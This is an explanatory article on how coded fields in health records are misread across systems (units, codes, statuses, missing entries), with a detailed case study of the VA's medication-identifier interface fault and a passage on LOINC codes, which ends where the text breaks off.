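# AI agents and records whose fields mean different things in different source systems

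## What a coded field means and how two systems come to disagree

Hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and public agencies store most of their information about people in short coded fields, such as a number, a code from a list, a date, or a mark that a result is final. The staff who fill in a field know much about it that they never write down, including which unit their laboratory uses and what an empty box usually means on their own form. Little of this knowledge is sent with the field to another institution, where staff and software interpret it by their own conventions. The two sets of conventions usually agree, but when they differ, a value can mislead whoever acts on it even if it was transmitted unchanged.

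Clinical informatics, the study of how health care records and uses information, has long examined such misreadings because they can lead to a wrong dose. They also matter for AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might query three hospitals for a patient's results, compare them, and place an order. A nurse who has worked in one hospital for ten years has probably learned its laboratory's conventions, but an agent working across forty hospitals has to work out each laboratory's conventions from the fields or from documentation, if there is any.

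### What it takes to read one field

When a record contains the number 1.6, a reader first needs to know what was measured, and the code supplies that. A code is a short string that stands for a defined concept, and it has meaning only within the code system that defines it. HL7's *Using Codes in Resources* therefore pairs every code with the address of its code system. (HL7, or Health Level Seven International, publishes the main standards for exchanging health data.) Software often leaves out the address. According to HL7, it is not unusual for an application to keep standard and in-house codes in one table, where the only thing distinguishing them is that some look like standard codes.

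A code can also be ambiguous if the version of its code system isn't given. HL7's *Code Systems* gives the example of ICD-9-CM, an older US list of diagnosis codes, whose maintainers retired some codes and later reused them with different meanings.

The unit can also be missing or unexpected. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.34 billion laboratory results from about 10 million US cancer patients. Of these results, 92.7% had a unit and 73.1% had the correct one. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because the study accepted only one chosen unit for each test and did not count harmless synonyms as correct.

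A reference range is the interval a laboratory regards as normal, and it may apply only to some patients. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Laboratory Tests Reference Ranges* (2025) lists its range as 0.50–1.10 mg/dL for women and 0.70–1.30 mg/dL for men, so a result of 1.2 mg/dL is high for a woman but normal for a man.

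The status field shows whether a result is preliminary, final or amended. HL7's *Resource Observation*, which defines the standard record for a single result, marks status as an element that modifies the meaning of the others. A receiving system that ignores it could treat a withdrawn result as a finding. A result can also have at least two times, which may be days apart. The effective time is when the value was true of the patient, usually when someone took the sample, and the issued time is when the laboratory released this version of the result.

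Records seldom have a field that states why the data were collected. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson note that providers collect these data partly to care for patients and partly to get paid. An insurance claim can show that a laboratory performed a test and what the test cost, but the result is only in the provider's record. Anyone who treats the claim as evidence that the patient has the disease is inferring something the source did not record.

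### The software and standards in between

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a care provider keeps patients' records and orders treatment. Over 96% of US providers use one, according to Adams, Howe and colleagues (2017) in *An Analysis of Patient Safety Incident Reports Associated with Electronic Health Record*. An EHR exchanges data with pharmacy, laboratory, radiology and billing systems, bedside devices, and other providers' EHRs. So even one hospital has many source systems, in which someone makes a record, and many receiving systems, which read or store the record afterwards.

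An interface is the software and rules that carry data from one system to another. Most interfaces depend on a mapping, a table or rule that says which code in one system corresponds to which code in another. Three large code systems serve as common targets for mappings:

- LOINC is an international set of codes for laboratory tests and other observations. Each code fixes six attributes, among them the substance, the kind of sample and the way of measuring. Glucose in blood by mass (2339-0) and by number of molecules (15074-8) have different codes, so a correct LOINC code already narrows the possible units.
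- SNOMED CT is a much broader clinical vocabulary, arranged in a hierarchy, for diagnoses, findings, procedures and parts of the body.
- RxNorm is the US National Library of Medicine's system of names and identifiers for medicines.

A mapping to any of these can go wrong for ordinary reasons. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson explain that the information needed to choose a LOINC code is rarely in one place. The test's name may be in one field, the unit in another, and the kind of sample only in the name of the order. Whoever builds the mapping has to piece these together or guess. A laboratory may later change its method or unit, and the mapping stays the same because nobody told the people who maintain it.

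The formats used to send data also cause information to be lost. HL7 version 2, the older format, sends lines of text with each item in a numbered position. FHIR, the current standard, sends health records over the web as separate structured "resources", one for each allergy, prescription or result. Converting version 2 to FHIR requires a table that matches the old positions to the new fields. In the table in NW England Interop's *North West Genomics Testing Workflow (GTW)*, a guide for genetic testing in north-west England, position OBX-3 becomes the FHIR code, OBX-11 the status and OBX-14 the effective time. A conversion cannot restore distinctions that the old message never contained. A version 2 feed may lack the information that separates a diagnosis or an allergy from a laboratory result, and in that case HL7 accepts all of them in the format meant for results.

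FHIR has fields for nearly everything a reader needs to interpret a record, but it does not require all of them to be filled in. In Release 4, an observation must have a status and a code. The value, effective time and reference range are optional, and LOINC is only an example of a code system that can be used. Countries, projects and vendors can impose stricter rules. Without such rules, a record can be valid FHIR and still lack some of the information needed to interpret it. HL7 is still revising the standard. Version 5.0.0 is current, and *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* puts Release 6 to a vote of HL7's members.

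### Semantic mismatch and the errors that resemble it

A semantic mismatch occurs when a value arrives unaltered or well formed, but the receiver interprets it as something other than what the source recorded. Adams and colleagues describe the corresponding ideal, semantic interoperability, as the ability of systems to exchange information and use it with as much confidence as if it had originated in the receiving system.

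Several other failures look similar at the bedside, including data that never arrive. In one of the incident reports that Adams and colleagues quote, a physician entered medication orders in the EHR, but the orders never reached the pharmacy system and the patient missed a dose. In another, a pathology report did not reach the patient's chart. A nurse or a program can at least notice that data are missing. A semantic mismatch is more often a silent error, which gives a believable result and no failure message.

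A stale value was true when someone recorded it but no longer is. If the receiving system displays the original date, nobody has misread anything, although a hurried reader may still rely on the value. If the system files last month's result under today's date, the error is a semantic mismatch about time. A typing error makes the record false at the source, so a receiving system that interprets it correctly still ends up with false information. When a clinician opens the wrong patient's chart, the clinician may interpret every field correctly, but the fields describe someone else. Adams and colleagues excluded such selection errors from their count of interoperability failures.

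A typing error is hard to tell from a mismatch after the fact. Many of the records that Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson examined had the unit g/dL on a test that laboratories normally report in mg/dL. The source may really have measured in grams, in which case a reader should multiply by 1,000, or someone may have left off the "m", in which case the number was already right. The record alone doesn't show which happened, so they had to infer it from which reading gave a believable number.

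### Five kinds of mismatch

It helps to sort mismatches by which part of the context is wrong, since a check that finds one kind may miss another.

In an identifier mismatch, the receiving system attaches a code to the wrong concept. The reused ICD-9-CM codes can cause this, and drug identifiers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs have also caused it. The paper by Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson is about repairing such errors, yet one of its tables lists 26515-7 as the code for both platelets and glucose. The next table lists glucose as 2339-0. A program that took its mapping from the first table would record glucose results as platelet counts. Looking up the correct code is not always possible, because experts dispute which LOINC code some tests should have.

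In a unit mismatch, two systems record the same quantity in different units. A fasting glucose of 5 is normal in mmol/L but a medical emergency in mg/dL.

Granularity mismatches arise when one system records a distinction that another does not. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and there are two versions of the test. ABIM gives an upper limit of 0.04 ng/mL for the standard test of troponin I and 0.01 ng/mL for troponin T. If a receiving system has a single field labelled "troponin", a reading of 0.03 ng/mL could be normal or three times the limit. The mismatch is harder to notice with creatinine, because the test's name and unit stayed the same when the method changed. Most laboratories had moved to a standardised method by 2011, which lowered average readings by 12%, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault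 Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance*. Results from before and after the change are not quite the same quantity, and a record that omits the method doesn't show which one it contains.

A status or absence mismatch is a disagreement about whether a value is valid or what a missing value means. An empty list of medicines may mean that the patient takes nothing, that nobody asked, or that the list is in another system. FHIR has a field for the reason a result is missing. In the draft of FHIR Release 6, HL7 has also added an explicit way to record that a patient takes no medicines, or no known medicines. If the source records this, a receiver can distinguish it from a blank.

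The last kind involves the time a value applies to. Levels of the hormone cortisol follow a daily cycle, and ABIM gives a normal range of 5–25 μg/dL at 8 in the morning and below 10 at 4 in the afternoon. A level of 18 is therefore normal in the morning but nearly twice the limit in the afternoon. If a receiving system stores the time the result was issued instead of the time the sample was taken, a normal result can look abnormal, or an abnormal one normal. Urine results can be misread in a similar way, because some refer to a single sample and others to all the urine collected over 24 hours.

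### Creatinine and magnesium

Two unit mismatches with common blood tests behave very differently, and the difference comes down to arithmetic.

Suppose a 60-year-old man weighs 72 kg and has a blood creatinine of 134 µmol/L. Many US laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL. The American Board of Emergency Medicine's *Laboratory Normal Values* (2024) lists the normal range as 0.7–1.3 mg/dL, or 61.9–115 µmol/L, which implies a conversion factor of about 88.4. The man's creatinine is therefore about 1.5 mg/dL (134 ÷ 88.4), which is somewhat high.

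To choose a dose, pharmacists have for nearly fifty years put this number into the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. (The National Kidney Foundation now recommends newer equations.) iatroX's *Cockcroft-Gault Creatinine Clearance* writes it out as follows, with a further factor of 0.85 for women:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

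With 1.5 the result is (80 × 72) ÷ (72 × 1.5), or about 53 mL/min. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' *Laboratory Values* gives a normal range of 97–137 mL/min for men, so this man's kidneys work at roughly half the usual rate and some of his doses may need to come down. If the software reads 134 as mg/dL, the result is 80 ÷ 134, or 0.6 mL/min, which amounts to no kidney function. A plausibility check, an automatic test of whether a value is within the range its stated meaning allows, would prevent this calculation because 134 mg/dL is about a hundred times the upper limit of normal.

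The formula also circulates in a version for creatinine in µmol/L. HKCFP's *Equations for CrCl and GFR estimation*, from the Hong Kong College of Family Physicians, replaces the 72 with a multiplier of 1.2. For 134 µmol/L this gives 52 mL/min, close to the original formula's result. But the legend below the formula gives the unit of creatinine as mmol/L, which is a thousand times larger. Someone who followed the legend would enter 0.134 and get a clearance above 51,000 mL/min, which is also obviously wrong.

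Magnesium is the harder case. Laboratories report it in mg/dL, mmol/L or milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), a unit that counts electric charges. According to MSD Veterinary Manual's *Conversion Tables*, dividing milliequivalents by the ion's charge gives millimoles, and multiplying millimoles by the atomic weight gives milligrams. Magnesium has a charge of 2 and an atomic weight of 24.3, so a result of 1.6 mEq/L equals 0.8 mmol/L, or 19.4 mg/L, which is about 1.9 mg/dL.

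By most standards, that patient's magnesium level is normal. A reading of 1.9 mg/dL falls within the normal ranges given in MedlinePlus' *Magnesium blood test* (1.7–2.2) and Lewis' *Overview of Disorders of Magnesium Concentration* (1.8–2.6). BMJ Best Practice sets the usual threshold for low magnesium at 1.5 mEq/L, although some researchers argue for a higher one, under which this patient's level would count as slightly low.

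If the receiving system loses the unit and assumes mg/dL, the reading of 1.6 is below both of those ranges. It is also below the 1.7–2.7 in *ACCU Critical Value Alert Ranges* (2026), the alert limits of Accu Reference, a US laboratory, so a clinician or an agent using that range would have a reason to order a replacement dose that the patient does not need. But 1.6 is the lowest normal value in MercyOne's *2026 Adult Normal Ranges* (2026), and it is also normal for ABEM, whose range starts at 1.5. Whether the mismatch leads to treatment therefore depends on which range the receiving system uses. One unneeded dose would probably do little harm to someone with healthy kidneys, but it is riskier for a patient like the man in the creatinine example, because failing kidneys let magnesium build up.

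Any plausibility check will accept a magnesium result of 1.6 mg/dL, because the value is entirely possible. Accu Reference treats magnesium as critical only at 1.0 or below and at 4.0 or above. Suppose a check accepts values from *a* to *b*, and a misread unit multiplies or divides a number by *k*. The check is certain to catch the error, for any true value within the range, only if *k* is greater than *b*/*a*. For glucose, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson accept 40–400 mg/dL, so *b*/*a* is 10. Confusing mg/dL with mmol/L changes the number by a factor of about 18, so the check works. For magnesium, the alert limits give a *b*/*a* of 4, but confusing mEq/L with mg/dL changes the number by a factor of only 1.2. Limits narrow enough to catch that error would reject a great many real results.

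The same confusion appears in published reference ranges. UF Health's *Magnesium Blood Test*, from the University of Florida's hospitals, is nearly the same article as the one on MedlinePlus, with the same reviewers, review date and normal range of 1.7–2.2 mg/dL. But MedlinePlus correctly converts this range to 0.70–0.91 mmol/L, while UF Health gives 0.85–1.10 mmol/L, which would be right only if the original figures were in mEq/L. The patient's true level of 0.8 mmol/L is therefore normal on the MedlinePlus page and low on the UF Health page. NBME has the same inconsistency, with 1.5–2.0 mg/dL next to 0.75–1.0 mmol/L. A programmer who took conversion factors from the UF Health or NBME figures would build the mismatch into the software.

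The source laboratory's reference range is the field most likely to expose the magnesium error. The MedlinePlus range converts to about 1.4 to 1.8 mEq/L, so a reading of 1.6 shown with that range is clearly normal even if the unit is missing. FHIR has an optional field for the reference range.

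## Medicine and allergy records: wrong identifiers and missing entries

A laboratory result may come with a reference range that exposes a misread unit, but a medicine code does not. If a record holds the code for one drug while the patient takes another, the code is still valid, and a plausibility check has no range to test it against. This kind of failure happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres for former members of the armed forces. For almost two and a half years, a few VA sites sent wrong drug identifiers to a database that all its other hospitals relied on for safety warnings. The fullest account is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

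### From the new EHR to the old one

VA is replacing its old EHR, VistA, with a commercial product from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched first, in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. The other 166 medical centres kept the old EHR. Veterans may use any VA facility, and some travel a lot, so a patient with a prescription from Spokane may get the next one from a doctor who uses the old EHR.

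Warnings about dangerous combinations therefore have to work across both systems. VA designed the process like this:

1. A clinician prescribes a medicine in the new EHR. Each medicine has a VA Unique Identifier (VUID), a number that has no meaning in itself.
2. The new EHR sends the prescription and its VUID to the Health Data Repository, a database of medicines and allergies from all of VA's EHRs.
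3. A clinician at another hospital orders a second medicine for the same patient in the old EHR.
4. The old EHR fetches the patient's VUIDs from the repository and compares them with the new order. It warns the clinician if the medicines interact, if the order duplicates an existing one, or if the patient is allergic.

The second step went wrong for prescriptions that passed through VA's mail-order service, seven automated pharmacies that fill about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When the service processed a prescription together with at least one other, an error in Oracle's message instructions gave different medicines the same VUID. Only the copy in the repository was wrong, and the patient still received the right medicines and the new EHR displayed the right ones.

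Suppose a parcel contains the blood thinner warfarin and a laxative, and both reach the repository under the laxative's number. If a doctor at an old-system hospital then orders an antibiotic that makes warfarin more dangerous, the doctor will get no warning. If both medicines carry warfarin's number instead, the doctor may see a warning that the antibiotic interacts with the laxative, which a pharmacist would probably recognise as nonsense.

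### A false warning exposes the fault

On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an old-system hospital ordered a medicine for a patient who had earlier received care at a new-system site. The old EHR showed a warning of an interaction with one of the patient's existing medicines, but staff noticed that the two do not interact. Later that day, VA's pharmacy and IT specialists found the same VUID on different medicines, and by the evening the hospital had described the fault to VA's leaders. On 4 April, VA's National Center for Patient Safety told hospitals that the checks for interactions, duplicates and allergies were not working as expected. On 7 April, Oracle installed a patch, after which mail-order prescriptions reached the repository with the right VUIDs.

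VA took a week to find and patch a fault that had existed since October 2020. One likely reason it lasted so long is that when a warning fails to appear, the screen looks just as it does for a safe order. False warnings are visible, but clinicians see so many that they are easy to dismiss. *Identifying and Reconciling Patients’ Allergy Information Within the Electronic Health Record* (Vallamkonda, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 90% of drug-allergy alerts.

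VA's modernisation office wrote the test plan and Oracle carried it out. *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (Case, 2024) reports that they tested whether data travelled from the new EHR to the repository, but nobody verified that the data were accurate when users of the old EHR opened them. These tests missed the fault because a wrong VUID is a well-formed number in the right field, so it passes a test that checks only whether data arrive. The trigger was also easy to leave out of a test, since it required mail-order processing and at least two prescriptions at once.

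Congress questioned both parties in February 2024, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025). Oracle's Mike Sicilia said he wasn't sure why testing had not caught the fault, and that much of the testing was manual. David Case, the deputy inspector general, said VA and Oracle needed to test the process from start to finish. To catch this fault, a tester would have had to prescribe two medicines in the new EHR, send both through mail order, open the same test patient in the old EHR, and order something known to interact with only one of them.

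### Old records left to expire

The patch did not correct records already in the repository. Robert Silverman, who chairs VA's pharmacy council for the new EHR, told the hearing that either the new EHR could send the data again or VA could correct the records inside the repository. No process existed for either, and he estimated that building one would take about six months and take attention away from other repairs. In November 2023 the council withdrew its request for Oracle to resend the data. VA prescriptions are valid for at most a year, so the council expected the last wrong record to expire by 7 April 2024.

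VA explained in its reply to VA OIG that it also had to mark the old records inactive so that the safety checks would stop fetching them. It did this only once a record was 485 days old, so the last wrong VUIDs would stay in use until August 2024, four months longer than the council had assumed. Sicilia told the hearing that Oracle had delivered ten data files in 2023 that corrected the database. But VA, which was in a better position to know, said in its reply two weeks later that data from before the patch was still stored with the wrong VUIDs.

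VA OIG gives three counts of patients. About 120,000 had wrong VUIDs in the repository. Of these, about 67,000 had also received care and prescriptions at old-system hospitals, so a clinician there could have relied on a faulty check. The largest count, about 250,000, is everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded at a new-system site by September 2023 (190,000 with a prescription plus 126,000 with an allergy, minus the 68,000 with both). VA used this count because further faults were found in the same interface and VA could not tell whose records they had affected. Many of the 250,000 may have had correct records or never visited an old-system hospital.

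It is unknown how many of them were harmed. Neil Evans, who led the modernisation programme, told the hearing that VA had found no instance of harm from the faulty interaction checks. But this is weak evidence, because VA had not yet reviewed the affected patients' care. A thorough review would be laborious because a warning that never appeared leaves no record. Reviewers would have to rerun the check with the correct VUIDs for every order at an old-system hospital, then find out what happened to the patients whose orders should have triggered a warning. VA OIG recommended that VA decide whether such a review was needed and, if so, carry it out. VA OIG closed the recommendation in May 2025, but its status page doesn't list how many patients were reviewed or harmed.

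VA was also slow to tell patients. In the summer of 2023, a review team drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" between the record systems and asked veterans to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers. The plan for the letter had no date and did not say who would send it. When inspectors asked one site in October what it had done, a leader there said staff had taken no action because they could not tell whether the plan was final. VA OIG closed its recommendation on notifying patients in November 2024.

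A different wrong identifier in the same pharmacy software did contribute to a grave delay. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler, 2025) describes the case of Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran with lung cancer who needed an antibiotic in September 2022. When his wife asked where it was, VA staff said it was in the post and gave her a tracking number. The number belonged to another veteran's parcel on its way to Washington state, while Sands's antibiotic was waiting at a nearby VA pharmacy in Columbus, Ohio. He received it in a private hospital after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. His wife says he might have had more time without the error, but she does not claim that it caused his illness. VA later classified the delay as catastrophic, and its chief pharmacist for the area wrote that Cerner had received several earlier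 reports of the same fault.

Sands's case is also a reason to doubt the severity ratings in incident reports. From April 2022 to March 2023, staff at the Columbus site filed 566 reports on pharmacy safety. VA OIG found that poor usability contributed to 374 of them, and the site's safety manager had rated none of those as major or catastrophic. Sands's delay happened during that period. Either it was not among those reports, or VA raised the rating afterwards.

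### The prednisone patient

While tracing the VUID fault, VA discovered that the interface also left out some information about medicines and allergies and sent other information that was duplicate or incorrect. In one patient's case, two careful checks failed to catch a missing prescription.

A brain injury had stopped the patient's adrenal glands from making enough cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress. People with this condition may have to take prednisone, a steroid that replaces cortisol, every day. Without it they can faint, become confused and in some cases die. The patient's usual clinic, in Columbus, used the new EHR. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential treatment programme at a hospital that used the old one.

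Four days before admission, a pharmacist there reconciled the patient's medicines by comparing the patient's account with the data from Columbus. Those data lacked the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and memory, took no part. On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner went through the medicines again, and the patient answered "I don't know" to some questions. The old EHR showed an earlier prednisone prescription that seemed to have ended at least three months before, so the nurse practitioner did not order prednisone.

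The old EHR also gave a false interaction warning about another medicine that day. The nurse practitioner overrode it, explaining that the order renewed an existing treatment. The override was reasonable, but the false warning was the same kind of clue that exposed the VUID fault at the other hospital.

On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and told a nurse, "I need more prednisone." The nurse replied that prednisone was not on the list. The patient explained that the condition was lifelong and, by now faint and in bed, searched a phone for the prescription. The patient could not read it and handed the phone to the nurse, who found an active order for three 5 mg tablets a day. An emergency room supplied prednisone, and the patient returned to the programme that evening.

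Both reconciliations failed because each compared an unreliable memory with the same incomplete data, so the second check added little to the first. The spouse, who knew the medicines, was a better source, and so was VA's separate read-only viewer, which displays records from both EHRs. VA OIG's account implies that the missing prescription was visible there. An AI agent that read only the old EHR would have produced the same wrong list as the pharmacist, even if it ran twice. An agent could have caught the error by also querying the viewer or, if the diagnosis was in the record, by asking why a patient with adrenal insufficiency had no steroid on the list.

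### Manual checks in place of automatic ones

From 31 March 2023, VA told clinicians at old-system hospitals to check new prescriptions by hand whenever a patient had also received care at a new-system site. They had to establish which medicines the patient was actually taking, then look up each combination in a drug reference. One VA leader said veterans commonly take 10 to 20 medicines or more. For a patient on 15, one new order requires 15 comparisons before the clinician checks allergies.

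Nobody knows how well the manual checks worked. VA OIG found that VA's leaders had no process to confirm that frontline staff received or followed the instructions. VA replied that every hospital had acknowledged its safety notice of June 2023, but this doesn't show whether clinicians followed it. The notice also offered hospitals an optional software reminder that tells clinicians when a patient has been to a new-system site. Evans, who also sees patients, said that the reminder appeared on his own screen. Clinicians who have it no longer need to remember to ask, but they still have to make the comparisons by hand. In May 2025, nine months after the last wrong VUID was due to leave the system, VA OIG closed its recommendation to monitor the checks.

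The Inspector General doubted that staff could keep up such vigilance, and conditions at the sites using the new EHR support that doubt. Columbus had to increase its number of clinical pharmacists by 62%. The share of its pharmacy staff with at least one symptom of burnout rose from 54% in 2021 to 75% in 2022, when the survey began five weeks after the new EHR arrived. VA's head of pharmacy told the hearing that processing a prescription took about three times as long in the new EHR as in the old one.

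### Which of the faults were semantic mismatches

VA's records became wrong in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The wrong VUIDs fit the definition of a semantic mismatch, although the error arose in transmission. The VUID that reached the repository was well formed, and the old EHR looked it up correctly, but the result was a medicine that the source had not recorded. The old EHR could not have detected the error from the VUID alone and would have needed a second field to compare, such as the medicine's name. A search for patients whose different prescriptions shared one VUID might also have exposed the fault years earlier.

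The old EHR also listed medicines as active after clinicians had stopped them or the prescriptions had expired, but for a different reason. VA explained in its reply that the interface specification did not include events after a medicine was dispensed, such as expiry or discontinuation. The interface therefore met its specification and would have passed a test against it. "Active" was true when the new EHR sent it, but the old EHR presented it as the current status, which makes the error a semantic mismatch as well as a stale value. Clinicians took the absence of an update to mean that nothing had changed, but the new EHR never sent such updates.

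The new EHR had a similar problem between the screens where doctors order medicines and the software pharmacists use to dispense them. VA's safety team flagged the inconsistent statuses as a high risk in May 2021. According to the hearing's chairman, Matt Rosendale, Oracle released a fix in April 2023 that VA had to withdraw immediately because dosage instructions were getting lost. In February 2024 the next version failed a final test, and pharmacists were still entering changes twice to keep the two programs consistent.

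The third fault was in a button labelled "complete". Nurses in Columbus pressed it when they finished going through a patient's medicines, thinking it marked the reconciliation as complete. It actually marked the medicine order as complete, which made the order inactive without telling the doctor. By January 2023 nurses had unintentionally cancelled over 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients, including orders for medicines for chronic conditions. Patients could no longer get refills of these medicines, and doctors had to find the orders and enter them again. The site retrained its staff, asked for the button to be disabled for nurses, and had the pharmacy watch for new cases. In August 2023 the button was still there because VA had not yet tested whether removing it would affect other users.

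This was a mismatch between a person and a program, so the record was already false, as with a typing error, before any other system received the orders. Comparing the two EHRs would reveal a wrong VUID or an outdated status, but not a cancelled order recorded the same way in both. To catch that, someone has to notice that nurses are ending an unusual number of prescriptions, or ask the patient.

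### Medicine lists in two hospitals that share patients

VA's faults came from particular software, but medicine lists also disagree where nobody has reported a fault. *Medication Reconciliation during Transitions of Care Across Institutions* (the Houston comparison) examined 383 hospital discharges from January 2022 to March 2023. The patients attended a Houston university's clinics, which used an EHR from Epic, and received inpatient care from a separate hospital group, which used Cerner.

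The study compiled four lists for each discharge: the clinic's list before admission, the hospital's lists at admission and at discharge, and the clinic's list at the first contact afterwards. Software converted every entry to RxNorm. The median overlap was 94–100% for lists from the same EHR but only 6–7% between the two EHRs, even though the clinic's last list before admission should resemble the hospital's first one.

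Much of this disagreement was about how specific the entries were. One list might have "lisinopril 10 mg" and the other just "lisinopril", which have different RxNorm codes. When the study compared active ingredients only, the overlap between EHRs rose, but only to 29–35%. Comparing only ingredients also cannot detect a wrong strength.

The contrast between 94% and 6% is probably exaggerated. Both hospital lists came from a single discharge summary that sorted medicines into new, changed, unchanged and discontinued, so every changed or unchanged medicine appeared on both lists. The low overlap between EHRs is harder to dismiss, because when a clinician checked 455 entries by hand, the software had misread only 16. But as *Medication Reconciliation during Transitions of Care Across Institutions* acknowledges, the data could not show which differences were errors. A specialist elsewhere may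 have changed a prescription, or the hospital may have substituted a drug it keeps in stock. An agent that treated every difference as an error would raise far too many alarms, and one that simply merged the lists could give a patient the same drug twice.

### What an empty or closed entry means

Allergy records have the same problems within a single EHR. Vallamkonda and colleagues studied everyone who visited Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network, in 2018. Of the 718,315 patients with an active allergy entry, 37.1% had records that needed reconciliation. Duplicate entries affected 21,051 patients and the other discrepancies far fewer, so roughly nine in ten of the flagged patients must have been flagged because a clinician had typed a reaction as a comment. A doctor who opens the entry can still read the comment, but the software that issues allergy warnings cannot process it.

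The smaller groups are more troubling because a missing entry in them could mislead any reader. When doctors at Mass General Brigham stop a medicine, they can give "Allergic Response" as the reason. The researchers reviewed a sample of such orders for two types of drug, ACE inhibitors (for blood pressure) and sulfa antibiotics. In 47 of 137 ACE inhibitor orders and 31 of 174 sulfa orders, nobody had added the drug to the patient's allergy list. Someone who checked only that list would conclude that the patient could take the drug, even though a closed order in the same EHR gave an allergic response as the reason for stopping it.

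Many people whose records list a penicillin allergy can take the drug, and specialists can confirm this with a supervised test dose. Of 737 patients with an order for such a test, 55 had the allergy removed from their list and later put back, 36 of them without good reason. The EHR had no coded field for the test result, so after the removal, the list of a patient who had passed the test looked the same as that of a patient who had never been asked about allergies. The EHR also did not alert clinicians who re-entered an allergy that a test had ruled out.

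An empty allergy field is as ambiguous as an empty medicine list, and it may also mean that a specialist has ruled an allergy out. A closed medicine order may mean that the patient finished the course or had an allergic reaction, that a newer prescription replaced the old one, or that a nurse pressed the wrong button. A doctor should usually restart a medicine that someone cancelled by accident, but restarting one that caused an allergic reaction could be fatal.

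The source system should explicitly record the negative finding or the reason for a missing entry, for example "penicillin tested and tolerated" or "stopped because of a rash". If it gives no reason, the receiving system should treat the reason as unknown. Before acting on the gap, an agent should look for a newer prescription, a stated reason or a test result, and ask the patient or the clinic if it finds none.

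### Repairs since 2024 and the new sites of 2026

VA OIG has closed all nine recommendations from its 2024 report. In February 2025, it accepted the correction of the repository's data. VA had planned to release a redesigned interface that month that would carry expiry and discontinuation information. In August 2025, VA OIG closed the recommendations on the high-risk pharmacy faults and on usability. The closures mean that VA OIG accepted VA's evidence of action, but they do not measure how often the records are now correct.

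Clinicians were still reporting errors after those closures. Donovan Smith and Butler report that on 5 September 2025 VA told doctors and pharmacists to stop using a tool that verifies doses, because users could not tell which of its content was correct. Someone had first reported the fault eight weeks earlier. One doctor said the EHR sometimes recorded the wrong dose when he renewed a prescription, and a nurse opened a living patient's record and found an alert that he was dead. A VA spokesman replied that the incidents the reporters cited had not affected patient care and that the department had made hundreds of improvements.

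The sixth site to adopt the new EHR, a hospital near Chicago that VA shares with the military, started using it in March 2024 with many of the pharmacy repairs in place. By August 2025, VA had logged 48 safety events of all kinds there in which the EHR played a role. It classified 34 as minor, 13 as moderate and one as major. The article does not give the number that involved medicine data.

VA halted further deployments of its new EHR in 2023. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the department planned to resume with four sites in Michigan and add nine more in 2026. Shortly before the restart, VA had still not fully implemented 32 of the Inspector General's recommendations on the programme, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). VA OIG (2026) confirms that the hospital in Saginaw, Michigan, moved to the new EHR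 in April.

Evidence from the new sites is mixed and mostly indirect. In an August letter to VA, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, welcomed the progress the department described but listed recommendations that remained open, including some on major performance incidents and the programme's schedule. Oliverio (2026), in *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, reports that a former Oracle employee alleged in November that the company had laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. None of this establishes whether a prescription written in Saginaw now appears correctly in a hospital that still uses the old EHR. Comparing the two screens directly for a sample of patients would answer that question.

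The need for such a comparison will grow for some years, because each new site adds patients whose records must move between the systems. If a share *p* of hospitals uses the new EHR and a travelling patient visits two hospitals at random, the chance that the two use different EHRs is about 2*p*(1 − *p*). With 6 of 170 medical centres on the new EHR, this is about 7%. It rises to about 20% with the 13 sites planned for 2026, and peaks at 50% when half the hospitals have switched. The true figures are probably lower, because real patients mostly visit hospitals near each other, which tend to switch together. VA plans to double the pace of its rollout in 2027 (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*) and expects to finish in 2031 at the earliest. Until then, its clinicians and any agents that work for them will have to read records from both systems.

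## Laboratory results: one test under several codes, several tests under one

VA's two EHRs shared one set of drug identifiers, but laboratories in different institutions usually have their own names for tests, and each decides which LOINC code to send with a result. Two laboratories may choose different codes for the same test, and software that looks up only one of the codes then misses some of the patient's results. Laboratories may also correctly choose the same code for tests that give different numbers for the same blood sample, and software may then treat those numbers as comparable when they are not.

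### What a LOINC code specifies

The Regenstrief Institute, a US non-profit organisation, maintains LOINC and lets anyone use it free of charge. The digits of a code have no meaning of their own, and the last one is only a check against typing errors. The meaning comes from a formal name with five or six parts, which the LOINC users' guide defines. Two sodium tests show how the parts work:

| Part | What it specifies | Sodium in blood | Sodium in a day's urine |
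|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The substance | Sodium | Sodium |
| Property | The kind of quantity | Moles per volume | Moles per unit of time |
| Time | A moment or a period | A moment | 24 hours |
| System | The specimen | Serum or plasma | Urine |
| Scale | Number, rank, category or text | Number | Number |
| Method | The type of method, where it matters | Not given | Not given |

The sodium concentration in a single urine sample has a separate code, so a receiver that reads correct codes will not confuse that result with one from a 24-hour collection.

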